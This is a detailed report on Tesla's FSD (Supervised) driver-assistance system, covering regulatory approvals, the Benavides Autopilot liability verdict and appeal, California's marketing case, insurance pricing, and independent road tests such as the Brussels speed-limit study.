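The bloggers also reported problems that could occur anywhere. The car braked hard for pedestrians and cyclists who appeared suddenly, and in complete darkness it failed to detect obstacles hanging above the road. At one exit, it took the lane going straight instead of the ramp on the right.

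One tester compared version 14 to an experienced foreign driver in China who doesn't yet know the rules. This fits the listed faults, since the car controlled its position very precisely but didn't follow local rules about where it should be. The comparison also suggests that better steering and braking won't be enough, and that Tesla needs more examples from China.

The tests were short, and the article gives no distances or intervention counts. Two of the testers, including Chen, thought version 14 was broadly similar to version 13. Chen's main impression was that it drove more aggressively, which could make a wrong lane choice harder to correct in time.

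### Countries still waiting

In June 2026, Elluswamy showed a map of the countries, including Ethiopia, where Tesla was seeking approval. Alvarez (2026), in *Here are all the countries where Tesla is seeking FSD Supervised regulatory approval*, notes that the map already listed China as approved, six months before the wide release. Such a map is therefore not enough to tell whether customers in a given country can use the system.

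Taiwan was at an early stage. Focus Taiwan's *Tesla seeks approval for FSD (Supervised) system in Taiwan* (2026) reported that month that Tesla had applied to the Vehicle Safety Certification Center there. In September, the head of Tesla's business in Japan still described bringing the system to existing models as a plan, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：拟适时在日推自动驾驶出租车业务* (2026). Customers in Japan did not have it in early November. The Japanese government was then considering new rules for cars without steering wheels, but those rules concern Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles, so they would not by themselves permit FSD (Supervised).

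Israel had not approved the system by October either, but it may follow Europe's lead. *Tesla wins German approval for Full Self-Driving system, bringing Israel closer* (Zuckerman, 2026) treats Germany's decision as a step towards Israeli approval.

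## 2019 to 2026: who pays when the car and the driver both fail

If a car using FSD (Supervised) runs a red light, the driver gets the fine, but others may also have to pay the people hurt in a crash. In the United States, one crash can lead to several cases under different kinds of law, and much of that law varies by state.

| Kind of law | Question for the court or agency | Effect of "supervised" |
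|---|---|---|
| Traffic and criminal law | Did the driver break a rule of the road or drive with criminal carelessness? | The person in the seat is the driver, whatever the software was doing |
| Negligence | Did someone fail to take reasonable care, and did this cause harm? | Reasonable care includes watching the road and taking over in time |
| Product liability | Did a defect in the design or the warnings help cause the harm? | The word is a warning, and the car's methods of keeping drivers attentive are part of the design |
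| Consumer law | Did the seller mislead buyers? | The word corrects a false impression, but only for people who see it before they pay |

A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even when the driver is guilty of careless driving. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver admitted fault and a jury still held Tesla partly responsible.

### A dropped phone on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Card Sound Road, a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. The two-lane rural road was mostly unlit and ended ahead of him at a T-junction. He had Autopilot on, which limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that it would not brake while he was overriding the cruise control, but it continued to steer.

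McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) and Insurance Journal (2026).

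McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away. At 62 mph, that would have given him 11 seconds to react.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning. Autopilot switched itself off and displayed an alert 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 46 metres away. If McGee had braked hard then, at 7 metres per second squared, he would still have needed about 55 metres to stop.

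McGee had received 23 strikeouts for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again. He had already received one strikeout on this trip, and one more chime would have triggered a second.

### The case against the design

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued McGee separately, and he settled, according to Fortune (2025). In their case against Tesla, they argued that Autopilot had three design defects:

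- McGee could use it on a road for which Tesla had not designed it. The manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but nothing in the car enforced this.
- The monitoring did too little to keep him attentive.
- The car neither warned him nor braked for obstacles it had detected.

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect, neither of which requires the safest possible design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

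McGee's testimony was relevant to what consumers expect. He knew that he was responsible for the car and that it would not stop for signs, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and expected it to stop for a parked car. The plaintiffs cited General Motors' Super Cruise, which already worked only on roads the company had designed it for, to show that a better design was feasible. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't order changes, had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other manufacturers in 2017. Tesla did not respond, and argued in court that NHTSA had rejected the recommendations.

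The plaintiffs' hardest task was to prove that a different design would have prevented this crash. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. But a driver whose car does not steer itself has a strong reason to look up quickly, so Autopilot plausibly affected how long McGee looked away.

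In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a jury should decide the claims about design and warnings. An act can be a legal cause of harm without being the main one, as long as it contributed substantially. She dismissed the claims that this particular car had a manufacturing fault and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do. Florida law requires for a negligent misrepresentation claim that the injured people themselves relied on the false statement, and there was no evidence that Benavides Leon or Angulo had. A misleading advertisement can therefore give a buyer a claim that a pedestrian doesn't have, even if the pedestrian suffers worse harm.

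### The dispute over the crash data

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding Autopilot data from the Florida Highway Patrol after the crash. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports suggestions at the trial that Tesla had also deleted data its cars normally keep.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called this a false story of a cover-up. It pointed out that Bloom had rejected the argument that Tesla withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and had found that the plaintiffs' case had not suffered. Tesla argued that the jury should not have heard about the matter, and that its hearing about it alone justifies a new trial.

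One of the plaintiffs' experts used video from the car, marked with the software's detections, to show that the car had detected what McGee missed. Without such a recording, injured people would have little more than the driver's memory as evidence. The manufacturer knows best what its cars record and how to read the data, so a court needs the company's cooperation even when the company is the defendant.

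### How the jury divided the damages

In August 2025, the jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides Leon's family. It assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, which makes Tesla's share of the compensation $42.57 million and McGee's $86.43 million. Tesla does not have to cover McGee's share, which is far more than an ordinary driver or motor insurance policy could pay.

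The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. That brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

Punitive damages require much stronger proof than compensation. In Florida, a car manufacturer must have shown a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom had let the jury consider punitive damages because the NTSB had warned Tesla, other companies restricted where drivers could use their systems, and there was evidence that Tesla could have done the same. She also cited public statements by Tesla that arguably misrepresented Autopilot's risks, such as Musk's statement in a 2017 talk that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years. But McGee did not think Musk's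 statements had influenced his purchase.

### The appeal

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Florida's attorney general filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, and the attorneys general of Georgia and Alabama joined it, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition of business groups filed briefs for Tesla the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which led the coalition, lists the case as pending.

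The punitive award seems more likely to change than the finding of fault. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, but the parties disagree about which figure to multiply. Bloom used the full $129 million, which gives a limit of $387 million. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues for using only Tesla's share, which gives a limit of $127.71 million. It points out that under Bloom's method, a company that was 1% at fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. It also cites a 2023 case in which Florida's Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the defendant's share alone.

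The US Constitution may limit punitive damages to a lower amount. The US Supreme Court has suggested that when the compensation is large, punitive damages should perhaps not exceed it. The table shows what Tesla would owe under different rulings if its share of the compensation stays the same.

| Possible ruling | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
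| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Limit equal to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Tesla also wants the court to reduce the total award for the plaintiffs' losses to $69 million, which would lower its share to about $23 million. Its best argument against any punitive damages is *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to let the plaintiff in that case seek them, because Autopilot was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal courts normally follow such decisions when they apply state law. Bloom replied that *Banner* was at an earlier stage and that its record lacked the evidence she had about what Tesla knew and what other manufacturers had done.

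### Is a clear warning enough?

Tesla argues that it told drivers plainly to watch the road and that McGee ignored the instruction. The manual said never to depend on the cruise control to slow the car enough, and each time McGee turned on Autosteer, the screen told him to keep his hands on the wheel. Every licensed driver also knows that looking away is dangerous, and Florida law does not require a company to warn of an obvious danger.

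Bloom thought this was the wrong question. Driving while distracted is obviously dangerous, but the danger of relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision may be less obvious, particularly when the company's chief executive says Autopilot is safer than a human driver. She compared McGee to a captain who knows he is responsible for the ship but believes his first mate can steer it safely.

The evidence that drivers misunderstood the name was mixed. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. The same share of a million drivers would be 70,000 people. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, admitted that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused users.

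Warnings also work only if people read them. Tesla said that McGee had not read the manual, which under Florida law usually defeats a claim that its warnings were inadequate. The plaintiffs replied that the manual was hard to access because it was available only on the car's screen. The Chamber of Commerce argued that adding warnings about obvious risks would lead people to ignore all warnings. That is a fair objection to longer manuals, but it also weakens Tesla's case, because companies that know people ignore warnings can't rely on warnings alone to prevent foreseeable misuse.

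Research on automation predicts that people watch less closely when a system seldom fails, so a manufacturer can foresee that some drivers will stop paying attention. This is the main reason for treating a design that invites inattention as defective in itself. Blocking the system on unsuitable roads or locking out drivers who are repeatedly inattentive works even on those who haven't read the manual.

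Tesla and its supporters answer that such liability would punish companies for adding safety features. Tesla might have avoided the case by selling a car without Autopilot, since nobody claims that every car must restrict where people can drive it. Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms. Florida law does require courts to judge a design by the technology of its time.

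But a product can make driving safer overall and still have a defect. Suppose a system prevents 100 serious crashes a year and causes 20 by making drivers less attentive, for a net benefit of 80. If stricter monitoring led some drivers to stop using the system, so that it prevented only 95 crashes but caused 5, the net benefit would rise to 90. The risk-utility test compares the product with that better version, not with having no system. Tesla's argument about innovation is strongest when the better version did not exist yet or would have had serious drawbacks. It is weaker when the better version would have limited where drivers could use the system, because General Motors was already doing that.

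### What carries over to FSD (Supervised)

The verdict concerns Autopilot in a 2019 car and does not bind courts in cases about FSD. But both are Level 2 systems that depend on an attentive driver, so the argument about foreseeable inattention also applies to FSD. The claim about unsuitable roads is harder to apply, because Tesla intends FSD for any type of road. A plaintiff might argue instead that Tesla should block FSD in conditions it can't handle, such as blinding glare.

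Drivers can also reasonably expect more of FSD than of Autopilot. McGee knew that Autopilot would not stop for a stop sign, but FSD routinely does. If FSD missed one, it would have failed at something Tesla advertises, though Tesla also warns that this can happen.

In Tesla's favour, newer cars have a cabin camera, the name now includes "Supervised", and five strikeouts lead to a week's suspension. Cummings thought the 2023 recall, which introduced suspensions, would probably have prevented the crash because McGee would have been suspended that day. Tesla now removes old strikeouts after a few days, but many of McGee's were less than ten minutes apart, so he would probably still have reached five.

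The argument that nobody could have done better in 2019 will also be harder to make about a car sold in 2026, because more manufacturers now use cameras to monitor drivers. Musk still makes statements that lawyers could show to a jury, such as his 2025 reply that drivers could text with FSD on, depending on traffic.

### Defence wins, convictions and settlements

Tesla has also won Autopilot cases at trial. In 2023, two California juries found for the company, one in a case brought by a driver who had hit a kerb and the other in a case brought by survivors of a crash that killed the driver. *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. This probably helped the plaintiffs, since a pedestrian, unlike a driver, has not agreed to supervise the car.

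Having Autopilot on has not protected drivers in criminal cases. In December 2019, a Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. The Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023. A no-contest plea leads to a conviction without an admission of guilt.

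Many suits against Tesla never reach a jury, because judges dismiss them or the company settles. Tesla settled one of the first suits over a death involving FSD itself. In 2023, 71-year-old Johna Story got out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed and killed her. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the settlement terms are undisclosed, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). NHTSA is still investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility.

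In September 2026, Tesla settled another suit over a death involving Autopilot (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). A settlement gives the family money without years of appeals, but it leaves no ruling on whether the design was defective. Because Tesla can settle the cases it expects to lose, its trial record is a poor guide to how strong the settled claims were.

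In June 2026, a family in Katy, Texas, sued Tesla and the driver of a Model 3 that crashed into their home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver says the car was on Autopilot (Stan, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, 2026), but Tesla's head of AI disputes the driver's account (ABC News, *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode*, 2026). The court will first have to establish which system was on, if any, and what the driver was doing with the pedals. As in *Benavides*, much of the answer will probably come from the car's data.

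### California's case over the names

In November 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published these claims, and they still can't, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The DMV did not have to prove that the advertising had caused a crash.

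Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla argued the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found that the marketing broke state law. The judge wrote that the name Autopilot followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", and recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California.

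The DMV adopted the findings in December 2025 but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to change how it used "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV decided not to suspend sales, according to ClickOrlando's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026).

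The case changed Tesla's advertising but did not interrupt its sales. Two months later, however, Tesla replaced the "Autopilot" label in the cars' menus with "Self-Driving", which describes a lane-keeping function even less accurately. The advertising change also came too late for people who had bought their cars because of the earlier claims.

### Owners who paid for autonomy

Some of these buyers are suing Tesla themselves. Thomas LoSavio, who paid $8,000 for driving software in 2017, argues that Tesla did not deliver what it sold him. He does not allege that the software injured him. In August 2025, the federal court for Northern California allowed the case to proceed as a class action for certain California buyers. Most other customers can't join because they agreed to settle disputes with Tesla through private arbitration.

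Adding "Supervised" to the name in 2024 does little to answer these claims, because it doesn't change what Tesla promised in 2016 or 2017. Someone who subscribed in 2026, after reading that the car needs constant supervision, would have a much weaker case.

Musk's admission that HW3 computers can't support unsupervised driving helps owners of those cars show that Tesla's statements about the hardware were wrong, but it doesn't show that the company knew this when it made them. The owners' losses are also hard to calculate because the software they received has some value. If a buyer paid $10,000 for eventual autonomy and received driver assistance worth $4,000, the loss would be $6,000. A free computer upgrade or a discount on a new car could reduce that loss.

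### How insurers price supervised miles

After most crashes, nobody sues Tesla, and the driver's insurer pays the people the driver injured. Having FSD on does not change this, because the driver is still responsible for supervising it. To recover part of the cost from Tesla, the insurer would have to prove a defect. If a court placed 33% of the fault on Tesla for a $30,000 claim, the insurer would recover $9,900, which is probably less than experts would charge to analyse the software.

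Insurers can instead adjust the price. In January 2026, the US company Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual rate per mile when FSD is on, starting in Arizona. If the usual rate were 10 cents a mile, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would pay $1,200 without FSD, or $720 with FSD on for 80% of those miles.

An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so the discount is a sign that Lemonade expects fewer or cheaper claims. Lemonade may also be accepting a lower profit to attract customers, and owners who choose such a policy may be more careful than average. The discount gives drivers a reason to keep FSD on when they are tired and least able to supervise it.

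Insurers have interests on both sides of the *Benavides* appeal. If courts make manufacturers pay more often, insurers could pay less on claims against drivers, but companies' insurance against defect claims would cost more. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members insure both businesses and drivers, joined the Chamber of Commerce's brief for Tesla.

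## 2025 and 2026: version 14 tested in different settings

Version 14, which Tesla began releasing in October 2025, lets drivers choose how the car parks or stops on arrival. In the United States, Tesla also replaced the speed offset, which set how far above the limit the car could go, with the profiles that run from Sloth to Mad Max. A reviewer at Electrek called this a step backward because the old control let drivers set a speed to suit each street. The reviewer still uses FSD on the highway but drives side streets by hand.

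In version 14.3, from April 2026, Tesla rewrote the software that prepares the network to run on the car's computer, which can shorten the car's reaction time. At 50 km/h, a car covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so even a small gain can matter when a pedestrian steps out, as long as the network interprets the scene correctly.

*Tesla FSD 15.0.3 Release Notes* (Reed, 2026) lists what Tesla changed in version 15.0.2. Tesla says the car is better at detecting road signs, small animals, debris, potholes and deep standing water, and at choosing its speed in school zones and bad weather. It also slows down for speed cameras, which suggests that it sometimes exceeds the limit. If the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car no longer slows there. Tesla has also made driver monitoring less strict in the faster profiles, although drivers have less time to correct a mistake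 at higher speeds.

Independent testers have so far worked mainly with version 14 and its predecessors.

### Motorways and roadworks

Motorways have no crossing traffic, pedestrians or traffic lights, but some owners report that the software has trouble with speed limits there. *FSD 14.2.2.1 Still Reading Speed Signs Wrong*, by CG Cowboy, describes four signs within half a mile: a limit of 70 mph, lower limits of 65 for buses and 60 for trucks, and a minimum speed of 45. Each sign changed the limit that this owner's Cybertruck applied. If a car slowed from 70 to 45 mph because of the minimum-speed sign, traffic behind it still doing 70 would close in at 25 mph.

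A Canadian Cybertruck owner told Torque News that on a three-hour highway drive, the truck passed dozens of 110 km/h signs and read every one as 70, but drove at 100. The limit the truck reads is therefore only one of the things that determine its speed. Other cues, such as surrounding traffic, probably brought it closer to the right speed than the misread limit would have.

At roadworks, the same mixture of cues can make the car drive too fast. An owner in Arizona told Torque News that their truck detects the lower limits in construction zones but ignores them. The owner added that other drivers generally don't slow down there either, so the network may have learned this from people. In China, a tester's car slowed to 30 km/h as soon as it reached a roadworks sign. All of these are anecdotes, and people are more likely to write about a car that misreads signs than about one that reads them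 correctly.

Tesla organised a drive in Berlin for the German magazine Auto Bild before the European launch. According to 32cars.ru's *Auto Bild puts Tesla FSD Supervised through its paces in Berlin*, the Model 3 drove at up to 140 km/h, recognised construction zones, slowed early for pedestrians and gave way on narrow stretches. The driver had to correct it once, when it misread altered lanes. This is a good result for a difficult city, but Tesla had the chance to prepare for the drive.

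### Junctions, roundabouts and school zones

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a closed-track test of FSD at Mcity, a test site in Michigan. Robotic platforms moved a dummy car and a dummy child into the Tesla's path, including a case where the child crossed the road where it shouldn't. The Tesla relied on its own cameras and received no information from the test equipment. It drove at about 20 mph (32 km/h) and passed all ten cases.

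Passing all ten cases is good evidence that FSD can react to a child in the road at low speed, but ten cases are too few to estimate reliably how often it would fail. A car that failed in a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

In Queensland, Australia, transport engineer Zuduo Zheng and colleagues used a Model Y with FSD on public roads every day for more than 100 days. In *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, Zheng (2026) reports more than 500 safety-critical events, in which the driver had to intervene or the car revealed an important limitation. The team intervened on every trip. Australian cars were generally getting version 13.2.9 in the first half of 2026, so these results probably reflect version 13 more than version 14.

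Most of the events happened in everyday situations. The car often struggled at complex roundabouts and on steep streets crowded with parked cars. Once, where two lanes merged, neither the car nor the driver in the other lane changed speed, and Zheng had to intervene quickly. The car also mistook people on e-scooters for pedestrians, who move much more slowly. On one small bridge near Zheng's home, it weaved from side to side almost every time.

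School zones with speed limits that apply only at certain hours were among the worst places, and the team had to intervene there more than 90% of the time. In one case, the car obeyed the school limit in the evening, when it no longer applied.

Zheng also found that the car often drove with a precision that people would struggle to match. This is compatible with the faults, because holding a steady line depends on what is visible at that moment, while a school-zone sign requires the software to combine a number with the time of day. The truck and bus limits on the American highway are similar, because they apply only to certain vehicles. The Chinese bloggers' tests of version 14 showed the same mix of precise driving and faults.

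The 500 events can't be used as a failure rate, because Zheng gives no distance and not every event required an intervention. The team was also looking for problems to add to White Box Autonomy, its public archive of difficult situations, which also accepts reports from other users. The results are compatible with the CarsGuide reviewer's estimate that the system handles 98% of situations without help, which still allows for an intervention on most trips.

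### Slow streets around Brussels

The most detailed independent test of how version 14 handles speed limits comes from Belgium. Geert van Waeg of Johanna.be, a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested a Model 3 running version 14.2.2.6 in dry weather from 20 to 22 July 2026. The test covered about 400 km, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

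In the tests described in *Tesla FSD* (Machnig, 2026), the car drove in the Standard profile. The testers had set the speed offset to zero and switched off a function that adapts the maximum speed to the surroundings, so they had not asked the car to exceed the limit. A camera filmed the Tesla's screen and the road ahead at the same time. In Brussels, the testers chose 29 stretches, mostly near schools, where a 30 km/h limit interrupts a 50 km/h road. They drove some stretches up to five times, making 59 passes in total.

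| Type of street | Limit | Tested | Exceeded the limit | Wrong limit on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h stretches in Brussels | 30 km/h | 29 | On 16, averaging 44 km/h | On about 90% |
| Home zones, where children may play in the road | 20 km/h | 12 | In 5, averaging 26 km/h | In 8 |
| Cycle streets | 30 km/h | 6 | 38 and 42 km/h where nothing slowed the car | In all 6 |

The group's summary, johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), describes 44 km/h as an average speed. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) specifies that it is the average of the highest speeds the car reached on those 16 stretches, so the car may not have driven at 44 km/h for long.

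Even a short burst of speed is dangerous near a school. If a child steps out 18 metres ahead and the supervising driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared after 1.5 seconds, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops just in time. At 44 km/h, the car covers 18.3 metres before the driver touches the brake, so it hits the child without slowing. FSD may well brake sooner than the driver, but if it doesn't, the driver has no time to intervene at the higher speed. The group cites the World Health Organization's estimate that a pedestrian is nearly six times as likely to die if hit at 44 km/h as at 30.

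#### Detected and then discarded

At 15 of 21 signs marking the start of a 30 km/h zone, the screen briefly displayed the correct limit, but the car adopted it in only three cases. In 12 of the 18 failures, therefore, the cameras and the network had apparently read the sign correctly. In some recordings, the display changed to 30 and went back to 50 a third of a second later.

Van Waeg suspects that the software misreads the zone sign as the end of a restriction. A zone limit may also be harder to handle than an ordinary one, because it covers every street in the area until another sign ends it. The software has to keep applying the limit after the sign is out of view.

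To check whether the signs were at fault, the group drove seven of the stretches in a rented Citroën C3, which has conventional sign recognition but doesn't drive itself. It identified all seven zone signs and warned the driver when the car was going too fast. The Tesla displayed 30 km/h on only one of the same stretches. Zheng's suggestion that authorities could help automated cars with clearer and more frequent signs may be right for Queensland, but in Brussels the Citroën recognized the existing signs.

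Displaying the wrong speed limit matters because the driver is supposed to correct the system. Van Waeg compared the screen to a passenger who keeps telling the driver that the limit is 50. An attentive local driver will notice the mistake, but a visitor who missed the sign may trust the screen.

The controls make correction even harder. According to Machnig, tapping the FSD symbol opened a menu in which the driver could set the speed up to 50% above the detected limit, but not below it. To go slower without switching FSD off, the driver had to use the scroll wheel on the steering wheel, and the chosen speed appeared in small grey type.

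Machnig argues that this behaviour conflicts with the UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, which requires a system to reduce its maximum speed when it detects a lower speed limit.

#### Cyclists

On Belgian cycle streets, cars may drive but not overtake cyclists. The Tesla displayed speed limits of 50 or 70 km/h there. On a 600-metre cycle street in Winksele, it started to overtake the same cyclist four times, and on another cycle street it tried twice. The driver stopped each attempt.

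Part of the cause may be how Tesla got its approval. Belgium relied on the Dutch approval, and Dutch cycle streets have neither the 30 km/h limit nor the ban on overtaking that Belgian ones have. EVWire reports that before giving their own approval, the Flemish authorities designed a 5,000 km test to examine conditions particular to Belgium, including cycle streets and trams. Either that test did not reveal the overtaking, or the authorities considered it acceptable because a driver could prevent it.

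The group also found that the car was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often let them go first. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) mentions this finding in a single sentence, and its headline is hard to reconcile with it. The car detected the cyclists and tried to pass them as a driver might on an ordinary street, though a Belgian driver would have known that this street was different.

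#### How far the results reach

A campaign group tested one car with one software version over three days. The group looked for places where the limit drops from 50 to 30 km/h, so its 29 stretches in Brussels were not a random sample of all 30 km/h streets. If they were a random sample of similar places in the city, the true share on which FSD exceeds the limit could be from about 38% to 72%. On six stretches in Flanders and four in Wallonia, the car exceeded the limit by less than in Brussels, although the screen displayed wrong limits there too.

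The group also did not measure how fast people drive on the same stretches. Many probably exceed 30 km/h too, so the test can't show that FSD is worse than human drivers. It does show that the system broke a speed limit it had been able to read, and others can check this in the videos.

Tesla did not respond when Reuters asked about the results, according to Claims Journal. In a study published earlier that month, Tesla concluded that its cars don't speed excessively with FSD and match the surrounding traffic. Matching traffic can't fully explain the speeding in Brussels. In signposted 30 km/h zones where nothing slowed the car down, it exceeded the limit on 59% of the stretches and reached nearly 46 km/h on average.

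The RDW promised to consider the report in its monitoring. Xavier Lesenne, a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, called FSD "a learning system" that adapts over time and stressed that the driver remains fully responsible. But the network in the car doesn't learn from its own mistakes, so the car may make the same mistake at the same school every morning until Tesla sends out a retrained version. The improvements to signs and speed limits that Tesla claims for version 15 had not reached Europe. Schock notes that the first release left out German customers.

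### Car parks, darkness and bad weather

Much less independent evidence exists for other settings, including parking. Tesla says that version 15 displays several parking options at the destination and takes account of where the driver has parked before. Neither Johanna.be nor Zheng counted how often the car parked correctly. The risks also differ in car parks, where speeds are low but people walk between the cars and children may be hidden behind them. Scraped wheels and bumpers are probably more common than injuries, and an intervention count doesn't distinguish between the two.

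Darkness and weather are harder to test because they vary from one trip to the next. Zheng found that the car became less accurate when harsh or changeable weather obscured lane markings and the edges of the road. One of the Chinese bloggers reported that in complete darkness the car failed to detect obstacles hanging above the road. Neither said how often these problems occurred. Snow is the largest gap, because testers in Brussels in July and in Queensland were unlikely to encounter it.

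Tesla's fleet data can't currently fill these gaps because, as Tesla acknowledges, its fleet-wide studies don't control for rain, snow, wet roads, darkness or heavy traffic. This can distort comparisons with manual driving in either direction. If drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain, it is used in easier conditions than manual driving, but if they switch it on because they are tired late at night, its conditions may be harder. US regulators are separately investigating the effects of glare and fog.

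### Comparisons with rival systems

The Citroën, a cheap car, recognised zone signs better than the Tesla, but it left the steering and the speed to the driver. The CarsGuide reviewer compared complete systems and concluded that no other Level 2 system in Australia matches FSD. Both judgements can be true, because FSD can do far more than its rivals in that market and still be worse at a narrow task like recognising zone signs.

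For a fair comparison, a more ambitious system would need to drive the same streets at the same time of day, with the same rules for when the driver takes over. Results for a driving model from outside Tesla show how much these conditions matter. *EponaX* (2026) reports a test of that model on four routes in Shanghai. The car drove each route three times, about 240 km in total, including at night, in rain and on highways.

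The drivers intervened 64 times, or about 27 times per 100 km. Around 80% of the interventions concerned rules, mainly because the car responded wrongly to traffic lights or was in a lane that didn't fit the planned route. Only 12 interventions, or 5 per 100 km, had safety-related causes such as turning too wide. This rate was between 3.3 and 3.4 on three of the routes and 10.3 on the fourth.

So the same software on the same days could have a rate of 27, 5 or 3.3 per 100 km, depending on what the testers count and where they drive. AMCI's interventions with Tesla's version 12.5 also come to about 5 per 100 km. But AMCI drove in another country and didn't say what it counted, so the similar rates don't show that the two systems are equally good. The Shanghai results suggest that Tesla's system isn't the only one that has more trouble with traffic rules than with steering.

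### What owners' intervention counts measure

The most commonly quoted intervention figures come from owners who log their own driving. They include 174 miles between critical interventions for version 12.5.1 and 724 highway miles for version 13.2.

The latest figure is an estimate by Electrek, reported in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026), that version 15 would drive roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions if Tesla's claim of a 25-fold improvement is correct. Nobody has measured this distance. Electrek multiplied an assumed starting point, which works out to about 2,000 miles for the previous software, by Tesla's factor.

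The average distance between critical interventions depends on where volunteers drive, so it can mislead even when they report honestly and carefully. Suppose the software needs a critical intervention every 500 miles in cities and every 5,000 miles on highways. Volunteers who split their miles equally between the two would report one every 909 miles. New volunteers who drove 80% of their miles on highways would report one every 1,786 miles. Adding their data would raise the combined average, although the software hadn't changed.

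As in AMCI's test, the result also depends on how early a driver takes over. An experienced owner may switch FSD off before a junction where it has failed before, so any failure there goes unrecorded. Zheng's team, by contrast, was looking for failures.

An average can also be based on very few interventions. If volunteers log 10,000 miles with a new version and report five critical interventions, the average is 2,000 miles per intervention. Software with a true average between about 900 and 6,000 miles could plausibly produce that result by chance. An apparent doubling between two versions may therefore be due to chance, and many more people would need to drive both versions to find out.

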